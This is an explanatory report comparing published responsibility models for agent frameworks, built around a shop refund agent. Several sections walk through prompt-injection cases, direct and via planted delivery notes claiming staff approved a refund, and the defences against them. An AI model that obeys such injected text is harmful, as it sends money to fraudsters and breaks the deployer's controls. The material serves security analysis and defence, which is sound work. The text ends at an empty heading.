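# Accountability for agentic AI: who answers for tool execution, sandboxing and state in agent frameworks

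## What are the layers of an AI agent, and what does it mean to answer for one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, has software carry them out, reads the results and continues. For example, a shop's agent can look up an order and send the money back, rather than just describe the refund policy as a chatbot would. Most agents combine parts from several companies. One company trains the model, another publishes the software that connects the model to other programs, and a third builds the product. The business that buys the product then connects it to its own accounts and databases.

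This arrangement makes it hard to say who should answer when an agent pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong file. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where thirty experts discussed the problem. They say the law already places duties on providers, deployers and others, but those roles do not map cleanly onto a workflow in which different parties maintain the model, the tools and the services behind them.

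### The parties

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The agent can call two functions, one that looks up an order and one that refunds it. Six parties influence what happens next.

| Party | In the refund example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the language model | How the model tends to read a conversation and pick actions |
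| Framework provider | The publisher of the software that runs the agent's function calls, or the operator of a service that does so | How a request travels from model to function, and the default settings |
| Application developer | The software firm that built the support agent | Which functions exist, what their code does and what it checks |
| Deploying organisation | The shop | Which systems and how much money the agent may touch |
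| Connected service | The order database's host and the payment company | What each credential permits |
| User | The customer | What to ask for |

One company can hold several of these roles. A shop whose own programmers build its agent is both the application developer and the deploying organisation, and several model providers also publish frameworks.

An agent framework is a software library that connects a model to tools, runs its tool calls and keeps track of the conversation. Many engineers call this layer the harness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes the harness as a natural control point for monitoring and enforcement, because the agent's actions pass through it. Yet the brief's list of responsibilities gives "tooling and harness providers" only a one-sentence definition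 and no tasks, while it gives deployers several, including sandboxing, input validation and audit logs.

### One tool call, from start to finish

The developer first describes each function to the model, giving its name, purpose and arguments. The framework sends these descriptions along with the customer's message. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the descriptions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the top of the conversation. The model therefore receives the refund function as text. The application developer makes the important choice at this step, which is whether to include the refund function or send refund requests to staff.

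The model then returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it names the lookup function and supplies order number 4417. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it; the developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, must then run the function. No single party chooses the function and its arguments. The model provider shaped that choice through training, the developer through instructions and the customer through the message, but none of them wrote the order number into the request.

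Developers can limit what the model chooses. OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces arguments to fit the declared format, so an amount will be a number, though it may be the wrong one. OpenAI also advises developers not to ask the model for anything the application already knows. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund function should not take an order number from the model. Ordinary code should supply it, so that the model can decide whether to issue a refund but not which order to refund.

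Next the framework matches the name to a function and runs it. In the security guidance for its Agent Framework library, Microsoft tells developers to treat the model's arguments as untrusted input, like text a stranger types into a web form, and to check them against permitted values and ranges. It also states that every tool runs without user approval by default. So the framework provider set a default, the developer kept or changed it, and the shop may have added its own rule, such as requiring a clerk's approval for refunds above £100.

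The function also needs a credential, which is a key or token that proves to the payment company that the caller may move money. The payment company sees a valid credential belonging to the shop, but it usually cannot tell whether a clerk or a model started the request. Microsoft leaves authentication, encryption and connection details to whatever client software the developer picks, so the developer is responsible for handling the credential.

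The principle of least privilege governs how much that credential should allow. Under the *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. For the lookup function, this means a credential that can read orders but change nothing. For the refund function, it might mean a credential that can return money only to the card that paid, up to a ceiling. For that to work, the payment company must offer credentials that narrow, the developer must ask for one, and the shop must not hand over a broader one just because doing so is quicker.

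Some functions run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and processes that code can reach. The refund function is fixed code that the developer wrote, so it may well run in the application itself. A sandbox matters more when the agent writes its own code, such as a script to compare a courier's spreadsheet with the shop's orders. Without isolation, a malicious script could give an attacker remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. OpenAI says that Anthropic's library puts the whole agent loop inside the sandbox with the tools and files, while its own library keeps the loop, approvals and secrets outside and uses the sandbox only for computing. The second layout keeps the shop's keys away from code that nobody has reviewed.

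The order database returns a price of £62 for order 4417 and no record of delivery. The framework adds this result to the stored conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. An agent's state is what it keeps between steps or sessions: messages, saved checkpoints, long-term memory, approvals and credentials. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes four common ways to carry a conversation forward, including one where the application holds the history and another where the library works with storage that the developer controls. In both of these, the developer chooses where the record is stored and who can change it.

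The model receives the result and returns a second tool call, for the refund. The framework runs it too, and the loop continues until the model returns a reply with no tool call. The customer then reads that £62 is on its way.

### Tools that other people wrote

In the example, one firm wrote both functions. Developers can also plug in functions that others publish, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The payment company could run an MCP server that offers a refund function, and the support agent, the "host" in MCP terms, would connect to it. Anthropic created the protocol and, according to its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly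 downloads of its main development kits in July 2026.

In the July release, the protocol also stopped keeping a session between requests. A server that needs to keep state can issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument on the next call. The maintainers found that this works better than hiding state in the connection, but it also gives the model one more argument to fill in.

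The specification of the Model Context Protocol requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The consent step therefore exists only if someone builds it. If a library runs tools without asking by default, the application developer has to build it.

### Libraries and hosted platforms

"Framework provider" covers two different positions. One is the publisher of an open-source library, who releases code that developers download and run on their own machines. The publisher never sees the deployment, so it does not know that a refund function exists or what the credential allows. It also cannot make anyone install its fixes. Microsoft says it sets no limits on message length or request rates in its library because it cannot know what is reasonable for a given use.

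An agent platform is a hosted service that runs agents for customers, often on top of a framework. Its operator runs the loop on machines it controls, so it can watch calls as they happen and fix a flaw for every customer at once. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes such a service, where customers don't have to build their own agent loop, tool execution or runtime. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic handles the rest. The company keeps credentials away from the sandbox and records every model call, tool call and result in an append-only log.

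OpenAI offers both arrangements. With its Agents SDK, a library, the developer's server controls deployment, tool code, stored state and approvals, according to OpenAI. OpenAI runs the harness and manages the infrastructure beneath it when developers use its Agents API instead.

In practice, the loop and the code it starts may run on different companies' computers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted services can both work with a sandbox on the customer's own machines. A developer who runs the loop on their own machines can also enable Anthropic's web search or code execution tools, which run on Anthropic's servers. Asking who ran a particular tool call is therefore safer than asking who runs the product.

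### Why ordinary software is different

On an ordinary refund page, the customer submits a form, and code that a programmer wrote in advance builds the request to the payment company. In an agent, the model writes the arguments for that request after reading the whole conversation, including text from outsiders.

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the agent's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. A fraudster can do it directly, by typing into the shop's chat window that the courier has confirmed the loss and that staff have approved a full refund. The fraudster can also put the same sentences in the delivery notes when placing the order. The lookup function later returns those notes, and the model may act on them. Security specialists call this indirect injection. In both cases the function is genuine, the arguments are well formed and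 the credential is valid.

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from reading the input as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have such a cure, because a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Training a model to prefer its developer's instructions lowers the risk without removing it.

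He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can also reach its tools, and to rely for protection on ordinary code that limits what the tools will do. Citing an online exchange between two developers, he adds that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the shop, an agent that has just read a customer's delivery notes could file a refund request, as any customer can, but could not approve one.

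The Frontier Model Forum is somewhat more hopeful. It cites CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that outside text cannot silently take over a command. This is compatible with David C's view, because the model is still as easy to mislead as before and the guarantee comes from the software around it. A model provider cannot supply that protection through training alone, so whoever builds the framework and the application is responsible for much of it.

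### Responsible, accountable, liable

Here a party is responsible for a control if it has to do the work, accountable if it has to answer for whether the work was done, and liable if the law can make it pay. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the intergovernmental body's AI principles, makes similar distinctions but uses "responsibility" more loosely, to mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, calls for exactly one accountable party for each activity.

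The three can easily fall to different parties. Say the shop hired a software firm to build its agent, and the contract required a check that refunds go only to the card that paid. The firm forgot the check, and a fraudster's delivery notes led the agent to send another customer's refund to the fraudster's card. The firm was responsible for the control. The shop's manager, who approved the launch, was accountable for whether it was in place. The customer who lost her refund bought from the shop, so she will seek her money from the shop. Whether the shop can recover it from the firm depends on their contract and the applicable law. In a similar but smaller case with no tool call, the Canadian airline that CoSAI mentions had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed its bereavement policy.

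The framework provider's position in the refund case is harder to settle. If it published a library, it did not write the refund function and could not have known about the missing check. But it chose the default that let the refund go out without anyone's approval, though it may have warned developers about that default in its documentation.

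## How do published responsibility models divide the duties?

Cloud computing companies faced a version of this question years earlier. A business that runs its own servers is responsible for all of their security, but when it rents servers, it and the provider can each assume that the other is handling a task. Providers therefore began to publish shared responsibility models, which divide security duties between the provider and its customers. Microsoft introduced a paper on the subject in April 2016. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the customer has the most to do when it rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), less when it rents a managed environment for its own programs (platform as a service, or PaaS), and the least when it rents a finished application (software as a service, or SaaS). AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*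 applies the idea to Amazon's agent platform, making Amazon responsible for "security of the cloud" and the customer responsible for "security in the cloud". Data can still be exposed if the customer neglects its share of the duties. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, describes how Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records in 2017 because it had not turned on the access controls that Amazon offered.

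### Five layers and eight roles

The most detailed attempt to do the same for agents is the framework that CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May 2026. Staff of Cisco, Intel and Meta contributed to it, and staff of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell reviewed it. It is guidance rather than a formal standard, and CoSAI notes that its members may not agree with everything in it.

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers. In the refund example, the shop's refund policy and the regulations it must follow belong to the business and usage layer. The order records are in the information layer, the support agent and its functions are in the application layer, and the services that run the model and the agent are in the platform layer. The model and its training data make up the fifth layer. Earlier responsibility models for AI, such as Microsoft's, had only platform, application and usage layers.

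Eight roles share the work across these layers: the model provider, the data provider, the application developer, the user, the platform provider that supplies infrastructure, the service that runs the model, the governance staff who set rules and check compliance, and the "agentic platform and framework provider", which covers both the publisher of a library and the operator of a hosted platform. The deploying organisation has no role of its own. CoSAI divides it between the governance and user roles, and most of the appendix puts it in the same column as the end user, so the shop and the customer asking for a refund count as one party.

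The duties of the two roles at the centre of the refund case are as follows.

| Duty in the CoSAI role list | Framework provider | Application developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controls around tool execution | Primary responsibility | Supporting responsibility |
| Framework security and sandboxing | Listed | Not listed |
| Secure handling of state in multi-turn workflows | Listed | Not listed |
| Secure API integration | Listed | Not listed |
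| The agent's "cognitive architecture" | Listed | Not listed |
| Application-level security controls | Not listed | Listed |
| Input validation and output filtering | Not listed | Listed |
| User access control | Not listed | Listed |

There is a good case for giving the framework provider more of the responsibility, because one safe default protects thousands of applications whose developers never considered the issue. But the check that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase has to be in code the developer writes or in a limit the payment company enforces. CoSAI does not explain where primary responsibility ends and supporting responsibility begins, so it is unclear which party should have caught the missing check.

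### One accountable party, or several?

CoSAI requires one accountable party for each activity. It wants to prevent what commonly happens after an incident involving several vendors, when the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant and the application team blames the model's limits.

A worked example applies the rule to a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for keeping tenants' processes separate. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, input validation and data access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the records. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having an incident plan. Because each control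 has its own owner, nobody has to assign blame for the whole leak. This division is sensible, but it omits the framework provider. Some software must have connected the chatbot to the database, and under the role list the framework provider is largely responsible for the safety of that connection.

A matrix in CoSAI's appendix conflicts with its role list. The matrix covers four activities in the application layer: design and implementation, plugins and data connections, safety systems, and integration security. For all four, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable and gives the agentic provider only a "support" role. But the role list gives the framework provider responsibility for secure API integration and the primary duty for tool safety.

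CoSAI's matrix grades both who does the work and who answers for it. Its conflict with the role list is therefore hard to explain as the framework provider building a control and the developer answering for whether it is in place. The matrix gives the grade for doing the work, "responsible", to the end user or organisation. Read literally, this means the shop or its customer must carry out the integration security of an agent that a software firm built. Three of the appendix matrices have a column for the framework provider, and all twelve entries in those columns read "support". None of the twelve rows mentions sandboxing, tool execution or stored state by name. In a separate passage on agent runtimes, CoSAI gives secure containers and resource isolation to platform providers, although the role list gives sandboxing to framework providers.

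The matrix's rows probably come from older models. The plugins, design, infrastructure and safety systems in Microsoft's application layer closely match CoSAI's four activities, and CoSAI says it expanded existing three-layer models. Those models divide work between a service provider and its customer. If CoSAI added the column for framework providers later, the main duties in each row would already have been assigned.

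CoSAI divides the duties better in its notes on access to tools. Agentic providers implement a permission system, application developers design the access boundaries, organisations set business rules and monitor use, and platform providers supply secure gateways and rate limits. In the refund example, the framework provider would build a way to pause a tool call for approval, the software firm would switch it on for refunds and write the card check, and the shop would choose the £100 threshold. This splits one vague activity into smaller ones that each have a single owner, as the rule requires.

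### How autonomy moves accountability

CoSAI also divides the duties differently depending on how independently an agent works. It rates independence on a scale adapted from one that the engineering body SAE wrote for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carries out the whole task | Provide information | User or organisation |
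| L1 | Starts each action | Take single steps | User or organisation |
| L2 | Reviews and approves plans | Act after approval | Application developer |
| L3 | Watches actively | Act within guardrails | Application developer |
| L4 | Handles exceptions | Act alone within one domain | Developer and framework provider together |
| L5 | Reviews afterwards | Make decisions across domains | Developer and framework provider together |

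At the two lowest levels, a person starts or approves every operation, so the person or their organisation answers for it. As people step back, accountability passes to whoever builds the controls that replace them. The developer must build an approval process at L2 and enforce guardrails at L3. At both levels, the framework provider is responsible for reliable monitoring and boundary enforcement, which the developer configures. At L4 and L5, the framework provider "assumes shared accountability" with the developer. The organisation still answers for setting the agent's boundaries and the rules on when a person steps in.

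The scale's shared accountability for an agent's behaviour contradicts the rule of one accountable party. CoSAI's list of evidence also breaks the rule by naming both the developer and the agentic provider as accountable for the application layer. CoSAI could restore the rule by splitting "agent behaviour" into smaller activities, as it does for tool access, but it does not.

The scale is also hard to apply to one agent as a whole. Suppose the shop has a clerk approve refunds above £100 and lets the agent pay smaller ones alone. The large refunds are at L2 and the small ones at L4. If the shop raises the threshold to £500, the developer and the framework provider become jointly accountable for refunds between the two amounts, for which the developer alone was accountable before. CoSAI has organisations classify their own agents, so the shop could change what the framework provider answers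 for without telling it. The operator of a hosted platform might notice the new setting, but the publisher of a library would not. CoSAI recommends contract clauses for L5 that cover the agent's decisions across domains, but a developer who downloads a free library has usually negotiated no contract with its publisher.

### How hosting moves accountability

A further matrix assigns each kind of text that reaches the model, and the answer depends on the hosting arrangement.

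| Text the model receives | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Built-in model safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

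Responsibility for planning and multi-step prompts is divided in the same way as for tool-calling prompts. If the software firm runs the support agent on rented machines, the firm is the customer and answers for the text that leads to a tool call. If it builds on a hosted agent platform (PaaS), the platform's operator answers for that text. If the shop buys a finished support product, the product's developer does. The framework provider is therefore accountable here under PaaS, although it has only a supporting role in the application matrix.

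The reasoning is understandable, because a platform operator may write the hidden instructions that tell a model how to call tools, but the categories overlap. CoSAI does not define a tool-calling prompt. The developer writes the description of the refund function, and OpenAI's software places such descriptions in the system message. On a hosted platform, the same description would belong to the customer as part of the system prompt and to the agentic provider as a tool-calling prompt. The fraudster's delivery notes are a worse problem. They reach the model as a lookup result, and the closest category is retrieved documents, the only row CoSAI marks "shared" instead of naming a party.

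The overview of hosting models has a similar defect. For IaaS, CoSAI marks the application layer as "customer-owned", which its key defines as the provider offering no default controls. In the next row, it marks the same layer as "provider-managed", meaning the provider owns and operates it. A more detailed list later in the appendix gives the application to the customer, which is presumably what CoSAI intended.

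CoSAI's framework identifies who is accountable and what evidence demonstrates it. It expressly excludes liability, which, like enforcement and the duty to put things right, depends on regulation, contracts and internal policy. It advises organisations to settle consequences and remedies in their contracts at each boundary between layers. The contradictions will matter most in those negotiations, where a framework provider could cite the document's application matrix and a developer its role list.

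### What the model developers propose

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief a week after CoSAI's framework and divided responsibility quite differently. Model developers should anticipate how people will deploy their models, assess the general risks and keep improving defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory. The brief assigns sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring and validation to deployers. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much to trust it, and outside services such as merchants may be able to detect the limits of an agent's authority. The brief mostly describes what each party "can" do, so it is closer to advice than to a set of duties.

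The Frontier Model Forum also states that guidance should match the layers each actor directly controls. Framework providers control the harness, so by that principle the brief should give them their own tasks, but it gives them none.

Part of this division appeared three months earlier in Anthropic's (2026) filing to NIST, dated 9 March, which described four layers that determine what an agent can do: the model, its tools, the harness and the environment. Anthropic argued that most security testing concentrates on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage follows a failure. A successful prompt injection can do little harm if the model runs in a tight sandbox with few tools, but a great deal if it has broad access to files and stored credentials. Anthropic therefore recommended that organisations building agents sandbox them, narrow their credentials and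 keep each session's memory separate.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post for a wider audience published on 9 April 2026, covers the same four parts. The company does not assign an owner to each part in either text. It says that model developers have work to do on robustness and that deployers can draw on established practices, and it encourages customers to think carefully about tools, data and permissions. It also says that security depends on "choices made by every party involved".

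Some readers have found a firmer division there. Pik writes that the model provider owns the model and the deploying organisation owns the other three layers. He is chief technology officer of Backslash, which sells security software for those three layers. He calls this division the core message of the framework, but that is his interpretation. It fits badly with Anthropic's products, since Anthropic supplies much of the harness and environment for Claude Code and for its hosted agents. It also leaves no room for an independent framework provider or application developer.

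Publications also define "harness" differently. The Frontier Model Forum uses it to mean the software that manages everything except the model's reasoning, including tool execution, memory and saved state. In its April post, Anthropic uses it to mean the instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. In its March filing, Anthropic describes the harness as a wrapper that formats tool calls and runs the loop. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes both the software and its operational configuration. A framework provider writes most of the software, but a developer or a shop writes the expense rule. A contract that made one party accountable for "the harness" would therefore cover very different work depending on the definition.

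Anthropic also describes a failure that these divisions handle poorly, in which nobody attacks the agent and no control breaks. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. The agent had permission to delete emails and was trying to do what the user asked. The duties usually listed, such as sandboxing and input validation, would not have prevented this. CoSAI's autonomy levels come closest to assigning responsibility for it, because they make someone accountable for the agent's behaviour whether or not an attacker was involved.

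### What cloud providers accept

The cloud providers' documents are narrower, but they describe particular products and state what the provider will do. When CoSAI published its framework, it noted that Amazon had not published a shared responsibility model for AI. Amazon's documentation now includes lists of shared responsibilities for its agent products, including a managed harness, which is a ready-made agent loop that Amazon runs.

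AWS's *Security and access controls* makes Amazon responsible for the infrastructure, isolation between sessions, operating system patches and the harness code. The customer is responsible for access controls, securing the commands that run in a session, matching sessions to users, and "input validation and prompt injection prevention". Amazon checks that a request has the right structure, but it does not inspect what a prompt means or restrict how the agent behaves. Any authenticated caller can reach every tool the customer has configured. The customer can add a gateway that checks each tool call against policies the customer must write.

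Duties can differ even between products from the same provider. A caller could try to skip the model by sending a request that already contains a tool call, for example one that runs a shell command. AWS rejects such requests on its managed harness, but on AgentCore Runtime, the lower-level product where customers bring their own agent code, the customer's code has to remove them. A developer who moves from the managed harness to Runtime takes on this security duty and might easily miss it.

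AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* takes the same approach to the sandbox. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine, which Amazon is responsible for isolating. The customer is responsible for everything that happens inside it, including the agent's contact with a management server that Amazon places there.

Google Cloud is less specific about its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform. Customers manage access, secure and monitor their own applications, install updated software images and comply with the law. Google's list doesn't mention tool calls or agent state, so customers have to infer that both belong to "applications".

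Microsoft's three-layer model usually assigns security duties to whoever performs the task, and Microsoft publishes a companion model for agents. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application stack, including the governance of plugins. It leaves much more to customers of its Foundry Agent Service, who build their own agents and are responsible for complying with the laws and safety standards that apply to them.

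### Where the models agree and conflict

The table sets the main duties side by side.

| Duty | CoSAI role list | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic | AWS managed harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tool calls | Framework provider, with the developer in support | Model developers improve safeguards; deployers validate inputs and outputs | Deployers validate inputs and outputs | AWS checks request structure; customer secures commands |
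| Sandboxing | Framework provider | Deployer | Deployer | AWS isolates sessions; customer secures what runs inside |
| State | Framework provider | Model developers defend against poisoned memory | Organisation building the agent | AWS separates sessions; customer matches them to users |
| Connections and permissions | Framework provider integrates APIs securely; developer manages user access | Deployer | Deployer | Customer |
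| Prompt injection | Developer, through input validation | Model developer, with deployers limiting the damage | Model developer, with deployers limiting the damage | Customer |

All four responsibility models assign the job of limiting what an agent can reach to the organisation that deploys it. This is reasonable because, for example, only a shop knows how much money its support agent should be able to move. The four also agree that better model training will not be enough. However, the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic should not count as independent sources, because the forum's list of practices for deployers repeats Anthropic's almost word for word.

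Published responsibility models differ most on who is responsible for the software between the AI model and the outside world. CoSAI's role list assigns tool execution, sandboxing and state to the framework provider. The model developers assign much of that work to the deployer, and Amazon makes its customer responsible for most of what happens inside a session.

Who published each document may explain some of this. The Frontier Model Forum represents large AI developers, several of which also publish frameworks. Anthropic sells models and agent products, and Amazon runs a platform. Each has a commercial reason to keep its own list of duties short. CoSAI's contributors and reviewers come from a wider range of companies, which may partly explain its longer list for framework providers and its contradictions. None of the four documents comes from a body that represents application developers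 or businesses such as the shop, which are left with most of the remaining work.

Self-interest does not make a division of duties wrong. Amazon's list has a practical advantage over the others because customers can read it before signing up and see that the provider will not screen prompts. CoSAI's role list is more favorable to developers, but framework providers don't have to accept it.

Each document assigns responsibility for the fraudster's refund differently. CoSAI's role list places the default that let the refund go out without approval under the framework provider's primary responsibility. Its application matrix makes the developer accountable, except at L4, where the developer and the framework provider share accountability. Under the Frontier Model Forum's and Anthropic's documents, responsibility would fall first on the deployer, who could have used a credential that allows refunds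 only to the original card. On Amazon's managed harness, the duty would belong to the customer, meaning the account holder, which could be either the software firm or the shop.

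## What do framework makers say they will answer for?

Framework providers also publish their own commitments, which are more specific than CoSAI's list and mostly narrower. They use security policies to explain which flaws they will fix, documentation to explain what they expect developers to do, and licences and contracts to set out what they will pay for.

### What LangChain treats as a flaw

LangChain publishes open-source libraries for building agents. It takes reports of security flaws in these libraries through Intigriti, a service that connects companies with security researchers. It asks for reports of flaws in a library's default behaviour and in configurations that developers commonly use, as well as leaked credentials and attacks on its build and release process.

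LangChain's exclusions matter more for agents. It does not accept flaws that originate in the developer's own code or appear only under non-default settings. When a framework runs developer-supplied code, configuration or integrations as designed, LangChain calls this "expected behavior". It accepts prompt injection only when it is used to exploit a flaw in framework code, because frameworks are "not designed to protect against a model being manipulated". It also excludes its own templates, examples and starter projects, which developers may copy into real products.

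Under these rules, LangChain would have nothing to fix in the refund case. The fraudster's delivery notes led the model to request a refund, the framework ran the function as designed, and the missing card check belonged in the developer's code. LangChain would have something to fix if the library had treated text in the notes as one of its own saved objects and, on loading it, run the fraudster's commands on the shop's server. The injection would then have exploited a flaw in the library itself.

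The policy is less clear about settings. LangChain invites reports on configurations that developers commonly use, which may not be the defaults. It gives two examples of settings it excludes, deliberately insecure configurations and relaxed versions of a secure default, and it may intend to exclude only those. Researchers would also find it hard to challenge a default under this policy. If LangChain designed a library to run tools without asking for approval, a researcher could hardly report that as a flaw, however risky it was.

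The programme has received 190 submissions and accepted 25 of them, or about 13%. This rate does not show how often LangChain rejected a report as expected behaviour, because the figures cover every type of report, some submissions may still have been awaiting a decision, and LangChain also rejects duplicates and AI-generated reports that nobody has checked.

LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (9 February 2026) applies the same principle to the company's products more widely. It excludes issues that affect only LangChain's users "without a LangChain-controlled vulnerability". For open-source code, the company rates severity by the realistic impact in common deployments, not the worst case.

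People at LangChain have disagreed about where the company's responsibility should end. Kennedy (2026), in *docs*, a draft threat model for the company's Deep Agents software, listed the attacks the project would not take responsibility for, with a column headed "Project Responsibility Ends At". Kennedy wrote that the project must provide approval gates as the default control for prompt injection that leads to arbitrary tool calls, but argued that LangChain cannot guarantee how the model will behave because developers can connect any model they like. A reviewer objected that prompt injection "interplays with a lot of other components". Another comment questioned whether one of the listed protections against dangerous commands existed outside a single component.

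Kennedy also pointed out that under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method for rating flaws, a library should be scored for "worst-case usage". LangChain's February policy does the opposite, which could give the same flaw a lower rating. The threat model was still a draft, so it is evidence of internal debate rather than adopted policy.

In an April 2026 proposal for the main LangChain library, Kennedy wrote that the library's shell tool passes commands written by the model to the computer without checking them. Kennedy called this intentional, because separate execution policies are supposed to isolate the commands. The tool's safety therefore depends on which policy the developer picks.

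In its general security guidance, LangChain tells developers to limit permissions, use read-only credentials where they can and consider running the agent inside a container. It also tells them to assume that a model may use any credential in every way its permissions allow. If the shop's credential can send money to any card, the developer should expect the agent to do so eventually. This is good advice, but it makes the developer do work for which CoSAI gives the framework provider "primary responsibility".

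### What other frameworks do by default

Microsoft calls security "a shared responsibility between Agent Framework and application developers". Microsoft's share is to supply the components. Developers have to validate inputs, secure data flow, configure the tools, and handle approvals, usage limits and authentication.

Microsoft tells developers to turn on approval for tools that change data, make purchases, handle financial data or do something irreversible. A refund function meets several of these criteria, but it runs without approval unless the developer changes the setting.

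Other defaults in the same library are more cautious. It logs the content of conversations only if a developer enables this, and it treats text of unknown origin as coming from a user, whom the model should trust less than the developer. Microsoft could choose both defaults without knowing anything about a particular application.

Microsoft also offers stronger protection through FIDES, an optional, experimental feature that labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels follow the content through later tool calls, and ordinary code checks them before a sensitive tool runs. If the developer of the refund agent had used FIDES with a suitable policy, the fraudster's delivery notes would have carried an untrusted label, and the software could have blocked a refund that depended on them.

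A separate open-source toolkit enforces policies and sandboxes execution. Microsoft divides the work so that Agent Framework handles "build and orchestrate" and the toolkit handles "govern and audit". The demonstrations that Microsoft (2026) published with the toolkit on 14 May include a retail customer service agent with refund fraud prevention, so Microsoft had foreseen the problem in the refund example. But a developer who installs only Agent Framework does not get the toolkit's protection.

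OpenAI leaves similar choices to developers who use its Agents SDK. As OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the library pauses the run and returns the pending request, and the application approves or rejects it. OpenAI's sample code, which is only a demonstration, marks an order cancellation function this way but then automatically approves every pending request in a loop, so a developer who copied it would have no human review.

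The library also supports guardrails, which are automatic checks on text or tool calls, but input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. If one agent greets the shop's customers and passes refund requests to another, an input guardrail on the refund agent would not run. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

Applications built with OpenAI's Agents SDK do not inherit the automatic review feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI tells developers to add their own review and offers the open-source Codex reviewer policy as an example. Isolation is also optional. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the sandbox feature is in beta, the developer chooses who supplies the sandbox, and that supplier's documentation covers how well the sandbox isolates code.

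Strands Shell, a tool from Amazon's Strands Agents project that lets agents run commands, has much stricter defaults. According to the project's *Strands Shell Security Model*, a new shell has no files, network access or credentials until the developer grants them. When the agent contacts an approved web address, Strands Shell adds the credential to the request, so the agent can use the credential without reading it.

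Strands Shell's maintainers are also unusually clear about what they will answer for. They treat it as a security flaw if an agent reaches a file outside the folders it was given or extracts one of those hidden credentials. An agent that reads a folder the developer shared is working as designed. The maintainers do not promise to stop attacks on the engine's memory, and they advise adding a container or virtual machine when strangers can run code.

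The defaults for shared folders are inconsistent. If developers use a configuration file, the agent gets a copy of each folder and cannot damage the original. If they set up the shell in Python or Node.js code, the agent gets direct access to the original unless they choose otherwise.

### Can a general-purpose library know what is safe?

The framework providers' best argument is that they cannot know which actions are safe in a given application. Microsoft makes this argument about message lengths and request rates, and it applies at least as well to tool calls. The function and arguments passed to a library don't show whether the function moves real money or runs in a test, or whether £62 is a normal refund for this shop. If the library required approval for every order lookup, the agent would be nearly useless, and clerks would soon approve requests without reading them.

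This argument is convincing for business rules such as the shop's card check. Even Strands Shell could not supply that check, because it cannot tell a good refund from a bad one once the developer allows the agent to contact the payment company.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of permissive defaults, because only the framework provider decides what happens when a developer makes no choice. If the provider does not know whether a function is dangerous, that is at least as good a reason to ask for approval as to run the function without it. A developer who knows that order lookups are harmless can turn approval off for them. Developers will also notice an unnecessary approval request the first time they test the agent, but may not notice a missing one until money has been lost.

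Strict defaults have drawbacks too, since developers in a hurry may grant far too much access just to get an agent working. The maintainers of Strands Shell warn against approving every address that begins with "https://", because doing so disables the protection against requests to internal systems. But a developer who does this has at least made a decision that someone can later find in the code, whereas under a permissive default the developer may never have made one.

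A framework provider could also require developers to state whether each tool needs approval, rather than choosing for everyone, and refuse to start the agent until they had. This would take a few minutes for the refund agent's two functions, but much longer for an agent with hundreds of tools. The provider would still not know which refunds were safe, but it would have made sure that somebody considered the question.

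### What licences and contracts cover

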